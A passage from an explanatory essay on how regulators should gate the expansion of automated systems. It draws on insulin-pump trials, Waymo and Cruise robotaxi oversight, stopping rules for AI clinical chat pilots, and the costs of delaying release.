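| Home, with a hotel stay | 124 | About 3 months, including 6 days at a hotel | Study staff at the hotel, periodic checks at home |
| General use | Patients aged 14 and over | From September 2016 | The patient and their usual doctor |

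At the camp, blood sugar was in the target range 69.9% of the time with the new system and 73.1% with the older pump, a difference that chance could explain. Medtronic continued anyway, which was reasonable if the camp was meant to check that the system worked safely outside a hospital. If continuing had required better blood sugar control than the older pump provided, the system would have failed.

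In the home trial, nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar in 12,389 patient-days, or about 34 patient-years. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one episode per person every 11 years. The trial had no control group, so Bergenstal and colleagues compared patients with their own results from a two-week period beforehand. Patients' blood sugar was in the target range 72.2% of the time, up from 66.7%.

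Insulin researchers had an advantage over companies that test cars. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces about 3.6 million readings in 12,389 days, and low readings give warning before a patient collapses. Neighbouring readings are closely related, so they don't count as millions of independent tests, but they still provide much more information than a count of emergencies. Hard braking is the nearest equivalent for cars, but it is much less closely linked to injury.

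The FDA approved the system about three months after Medtronic applied, and required a further study of how it performed in ordinary use. Medtronic tested it separately in 105 children aged 7 to 13 before the agency extended the approval to that age group in 2018. This process still failed to reveal that many patients would stop using the automatic mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed patients at a clinic and found that about a third had stopped using it within a year. Patients often complained about frequent alarms and requests for finger-prick tests, which patients in a trial may tolerate better than patients nobody is checking on.

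### What a sound stage gate needs

A system's expansion should depend on criteria that the developer can't change after seeing the results. Legion's 98% threshold in Utah meets this requirement, but officials have to choose a standard for Doctronic when they already know its results.

The criteria must also count the harm that supervisors prevented. Suppose a regulator in 2019 had let Waymo remove its safety drivers in Phoenix if its cars had no more than half the airbag crash rate of human drivers, a limit of 0.66 per million miles. Waymo would have passed on its recorded rate of 0.33, but failed if the regulator had included the crashes that simulations predicted without the safety drivers' interventions, which raised the rate to 1.15.

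A trial needs a stopping rule because it can become dangerous before it is due to end. Suppose a clinic would accept serious errors in 0.5% of chats and decides to pause the trial if it finds three such errors in the first 100. An AI that just meets the standard would trigger the pause only about 1% of the time, while one with a 5% error rate would trigger it 88% of the time. The AMIE study's planned pause after ten patients served a similar purpose.

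Stopping rules should cover supervisors as well as the AI. If Uber had checked a random sample of its safety-driver recordings each week, with a rule to suspend testing when too many drivers were looking at phones, it might have stopped before the Tempe crash. A rule based on crashes alone would not have helped, because the first serious crash killed someone.

Outside reviewers can correct for a developer's interest in a good result, but only if they can see the original records. California requires companies to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise case, the company's first accounts left out events after the collision, a period the requirement does not mention. The DMV can ask for further data, but a better rule would also require companies to keep data from the minutes after a crash.

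Software should be retested after a change, but not always by driving more miles. Another 50,000 miles on the road would have been a poor test of Waymo's software fix for school buses. Waymo could instead have staged encounters with a bus on a closed track and in simulation. If the repaired software still failed at one bus in 200, about 600 varied encounters would have had a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, provided that they resembled real ones. A predetermined change control plan likewise requires the developer to decide which tests a change needs before making it.

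Finally, someone must be able to restore supervision without shutting down the whole service. For example, Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets under the freeway restriction. The MiniMed 670G automatically returned to manual mode when its sensor readings were unreliable, though patients then had to manage their own insulin again. But Cruise lost its driverless permits altogether. A narrower restriction would not have been enough, because the DMV also had reason to doubt what the company told it.

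### The cost of waiting

Requiring a system to pass a test before it expands can keep out a dangerous system, but it also delays a good one. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report (Kalra and Groves, 2017), compared allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the 500 scenarios modelled, earlier release saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. One reason is that cars can improve faster when more of them are on the road.

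A 10% improvement in safety is hard to confirm. RAND itself calculated earlier that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of proving that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. A regulator that tried to release cars at 10% safer might well release some that were more dangerous than human drivers, and a series of deaths could turn the public against the safer ones too.

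Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from releasing a system too late or too early. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, the company counts about 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers, or one fewer for every 4.9 million miles. Delaying a fleet that drives 15 million miles a month would therefore lead to about three extra serious-injury crashes a month, if people drove those miles themselves instead. Releasing a fleet of the same size that was twice as dangerous as human drivers would also lead to about three extra a month. With a fleet a hundredth of that size, either mistake would lead to about one extra crash every three years, which is a strong argument for small releases when the evidence is unclear.

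Patients have also objected to slow approval. Some people with diabetes built their own automated insulin systems, while those who couldn't had to wait for an approved one. One group published its design in 2015, more than a year before the FDA approved the MiniMed 670G. Burnside, Lewis and colleagues later tested a version of the open-source software in a randomised trial with 97 participants (*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, 2022). After six months, those who used it spent 14 percentage points more time in the target blood sugar range than the control group, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The early users had been right about the benefit, but they had taken the risk without trial evidence or a company to call if the pump went wrong.

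Waiting does less harm when people can already use the supervised version. A patient in the first phase of Utah's pilot can get a renewal as soon as a doctor approves it, and a Londoner in a Wayve car reaches the same destination with a driver aboard. Keeping the supervisor makes each prescription or ride more expensive and limits how many people the service can reach. For a service with few users, several more months of evidence may justify these drawbacks, but the harm grows with the number of people who have no other doctor or way to travel.
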